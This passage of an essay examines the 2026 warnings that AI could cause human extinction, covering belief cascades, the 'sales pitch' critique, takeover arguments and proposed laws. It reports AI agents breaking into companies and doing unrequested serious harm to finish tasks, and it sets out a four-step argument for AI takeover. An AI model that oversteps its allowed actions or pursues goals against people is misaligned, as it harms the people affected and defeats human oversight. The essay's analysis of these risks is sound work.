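Lichtenberg's remaining explanation is a cascade, in which a belief spreads because people see others expressing it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one kind in 1999: the more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, and the more they repeat it. A related kind can occur even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right two times in three, and they announce their opinions one after another. If the first two agree, the third should join them even if her own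 evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A thousand people can then agree based on only two people's evidence, and they will all be wrong one time in five.

True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right. A cascade plausibly explains what happened among politicians and celebrities, but it fits Hubinger less well because he had worked on the problem for years. Even so, the insiders' opinions are not independent. Lambert says people at the companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

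All these conditions came together between February and September 2026, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. The July letter suggests that break-ins, anger and insider support were not enough without one person making a blunt claim.

### Is it a sales pitch?

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they are saying how important their own work is, because a machine that powerful must be worth an enormous investment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that investors put in billions more each time somebody announces that AI will kill us all. But he defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks the thread is useful evidence of what people at the companies believe.

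Marketing is a poor explanation of why most of these people speak out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that made the danger widely known, in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Yudkowsky wants to shut the industry down. Coxon gave up shares that hype would have made more valuable.

The suspicion is more reasonable when it concerns executives, who can use the same claim to raise money. Garfinkle reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. This may be only weak evidence that he is sincere, because Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards 2027, so he may have given up very little.

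Marcus could still be right about the effect. Investors have put a lot of money into AI while people were giving these warnings, but they could also see that the systems were improving quickly and that customers were paying for them. Nobody has separated the influence of the warnings from that of the improvements and sales.

When Amodei proposed new laws for the leading AI companies in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the industry was asking for rules that would suit it. Large companies can afford tests and audits that might ruin a small competitor.

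Sacks's charge doesn't fit Coxon's temporary ban or Yudkowsky's halt, which would hurt the biggest companies most. It is more plausible against Amodei's plan, although the plan's waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one would mainly restrain whoever was in the lead. A company can also profit from rules against a real danger, as DuPont did when governments restricted CFCs. The charge is therefore no reason to think that AI is safe, but it does give Congress a good reason to check who would choose and pay the auditors.

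### Why don't they stop?

Many people were more shocked that Hubinger and Marks went back to work the next day than by the warning itself. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, computer scientist Cal Newport accuses Anthropic's staff of saying that they are building a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping. Experiments about climate researchers with large carbon footprints suggest that audiences hold this kind of inconsistency against a speaker.

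Marks says that companies continue because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would take over. The argument for staying depends on how a careful company affects the race. Suppose its leaders put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if they stay and 12 per cent if they leave. Then they should stay. But if their presence makes everybody hurry, leaving might lower the chance to 8 per cent. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he left because he thought a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

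Newport thinks the companies could stop the dangerous part at once. An AI agent is an ordinary program that runs in a loop:

1. It describes its goal and situation to a language model and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out whatever the model suggests.
3. It records what happened and asks again.

He writes that most agents are harmless. The agents behind the summer's hacking belonged to a small class with hacking tools, hardly any limits on their actions, and a language model whose safeguards the companies had removed. They could also run for days without supervision. He expects that the companies would lose almost nothing by giving up this class.

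That seems too optimistic. Customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without help, and each improvement in that ability also makes a badly behaved agent more capable. The companies also had a reason to remove the safeguards, because the break-ins happened during tests of how well the models could hack. Newport's proposal would remove a known hazard but also make it harder to find out how dangerous the next model is.

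### How would it kill everyone?

Marcus supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine is superintelligent and wants to take over, but says he has never seen a serious answer to how it would kill every human being. He calls the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing. Brian Martin had made the same complaint about the biologists' paper on nuclear winter.

The fullest reply is an argument about goals. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set it out for Soares's institute in four steps:

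1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating a top professional to never losing to one.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. With current methods, these will very probably be the wrong goals.
4. A machine that is far more capable than people and wants something else would be lethal to them.

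Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a machine might harm people but not how. They consider this gap unavoidable, because someone playing chess against a far better program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. But a chess player loses when a single king is trapped, whereas the human species survives if a few thousand people do. Their argument therefore gives more reason to fear that people could lose control of the world than that everyone will die.

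Other critics dispute an earlier step in the argument. Lambert doubts that AI which helps design its successors will suddenly leave people behind, because he expects computing power, organisations and human decisions to slow it down. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly distinguishes AI safety from AI doom (Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Lambert concedes that the researchers he disagrees with have been right about AI's progress "again and again", and more so than he would have been.

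The science writer Philip Ball questions whether the people who make AI are the right experts to warn of extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects that a junior researcher's resignation set off a worldwide panic, and that journalists assumed AI's makers must know best. He argues that the industry has been allowed to decide what the debate is about. Marcus agrees that knowing how to train a model doesn't mean knowing how wars are fought.

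This is a sound point about one half of credibility. Coxon and his colleagues see models before the public does, so they are well placed to report how the systems behave and how fast they are improving. But they have no special knowledge of epidemics, armies or power grids, on which the later steps depend. Specialists in those fields could check those steps one by one, as chemists and fire scientists did for nuclear winter.

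The July break-ins show that, to finish a task, AI agents will sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for. This is stronger evidence for the third step of the argument than any available in 2023. It doesn't show that any system has the goal of getting rid of people or the ability to do so.

### The wrong harms, or the wrong war?

Seymour and Marcus both say that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing. Experiments on newspaper readers have found little sign of this, but they could not test whether it happens in legislatures. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that in the week after Coxon's thread, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was about to bring one AI-related bill to a vote, and it dealt narrowly with data centres. The House was therefore set to vote on a present complaint before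 it took up the extinction warning. This is the opposite of what the critics predicted, though one week in one chamber can't settle the matter.

*Today's AI Threat*, a Stanford University essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects to the one-sentence statement's mention of AI alongside nuclear war. It argues that comparing the two encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It likens AI instead to nuclear winter, in which one disruption leads to another in ways that are hard to predict. For example, false news makes people distrust each other, which weakens democracy.

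The signatories could answer that they had compared priorities and said nothing about how the disasters would unfold. They also named pandemics, which spread gradually. The main disagreement is about speed. Bensinger and colleagues expect machines to advance quickly from human ability to far beyond it, which would leave no time to watch a slow cascade of failures and respond. If they are wrong, the Stanford comparison is the better guide to policy, because governments could learn from smaller failures. But Sagan's warning changed little, so the comparison is not encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade governments.

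### Laws, promises and proposals

Governments responded quickly to the warnings of 2023. In June Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but both institutes continued under new names.

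In September 2026 members of Congress reacted within hours of Coxon's thread. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Dozens of others, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. But President Trump told reporters he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction (BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026)). The House also had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that people usually lose credibility by making such extreme predictions.

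On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause other advanced AI until the new regulator had written safety rules, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (Hajdari, *'A gamble with our lives'*).

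In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for "pacing" AI development, which he said did not mean halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

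In November, six other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

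| Status in early December 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|
| Law | The European Union's AI Act, which makes companies assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models |
| Law | California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; New York has passed a similar law |
| Promise | The Paris Call |
| Bill | The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence |
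| Bill | A human-operated "kill switch" for AI systems, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran |
| Bill | Licensed outside auditors for the leading companies, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan |
| Proposal | Amodei's legislation |
| Proposal | Guterres's global framework |

None of the bills would be easy to pass, and some are weaker than they look. The auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan bill would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough and recommend changes, but they could not force the company to make them (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

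### Warnings or break-ins?

Governments' response in 2023 is the best evidence that warnings can lead them to act without an accident. No AI system had yet broken into a company, so Sunak and Biden could not have been reacting to a break-in. But they were reacting to ChatGPT as well as to the warnings. It had reached millions of people that winter and made AI hard to ignore.

California's law, SB 53, has a clearer link to the people who warned. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement, co-sponsored a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which is close to what the former OpenAI staff had asked for. The warnings had less influence on the European law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, although politicians added the rules for powerful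 general-purpose models during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

In 2026 the companies themselves acted after the break-ins. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Pachocki publicly supported slowing down two days before Coxon resigned.

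Congress behaved differently. By 8 September, the break-ins had been public for seven weeks and the letter for six, but neither had caused nearly as much alarm as followed Coxon's thread. This may be partly because Congress spends most of August away from Washington. But the politicians who spoke up that week were plainly answering Coxon and Hubinger, so the two can be credited with drawing the attention.

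It is harder to credit the warnings with the bills, because Sanders was already working on his before Coxon posted, and Obernolte and Trahan had already presented theirs. The Paris Call's promise to share alerts about serious incidents directly addresses what happened at Hugging Face, but the Call sets no limit on how powerful a model may become, and Coxon thought such a limit might be needed.
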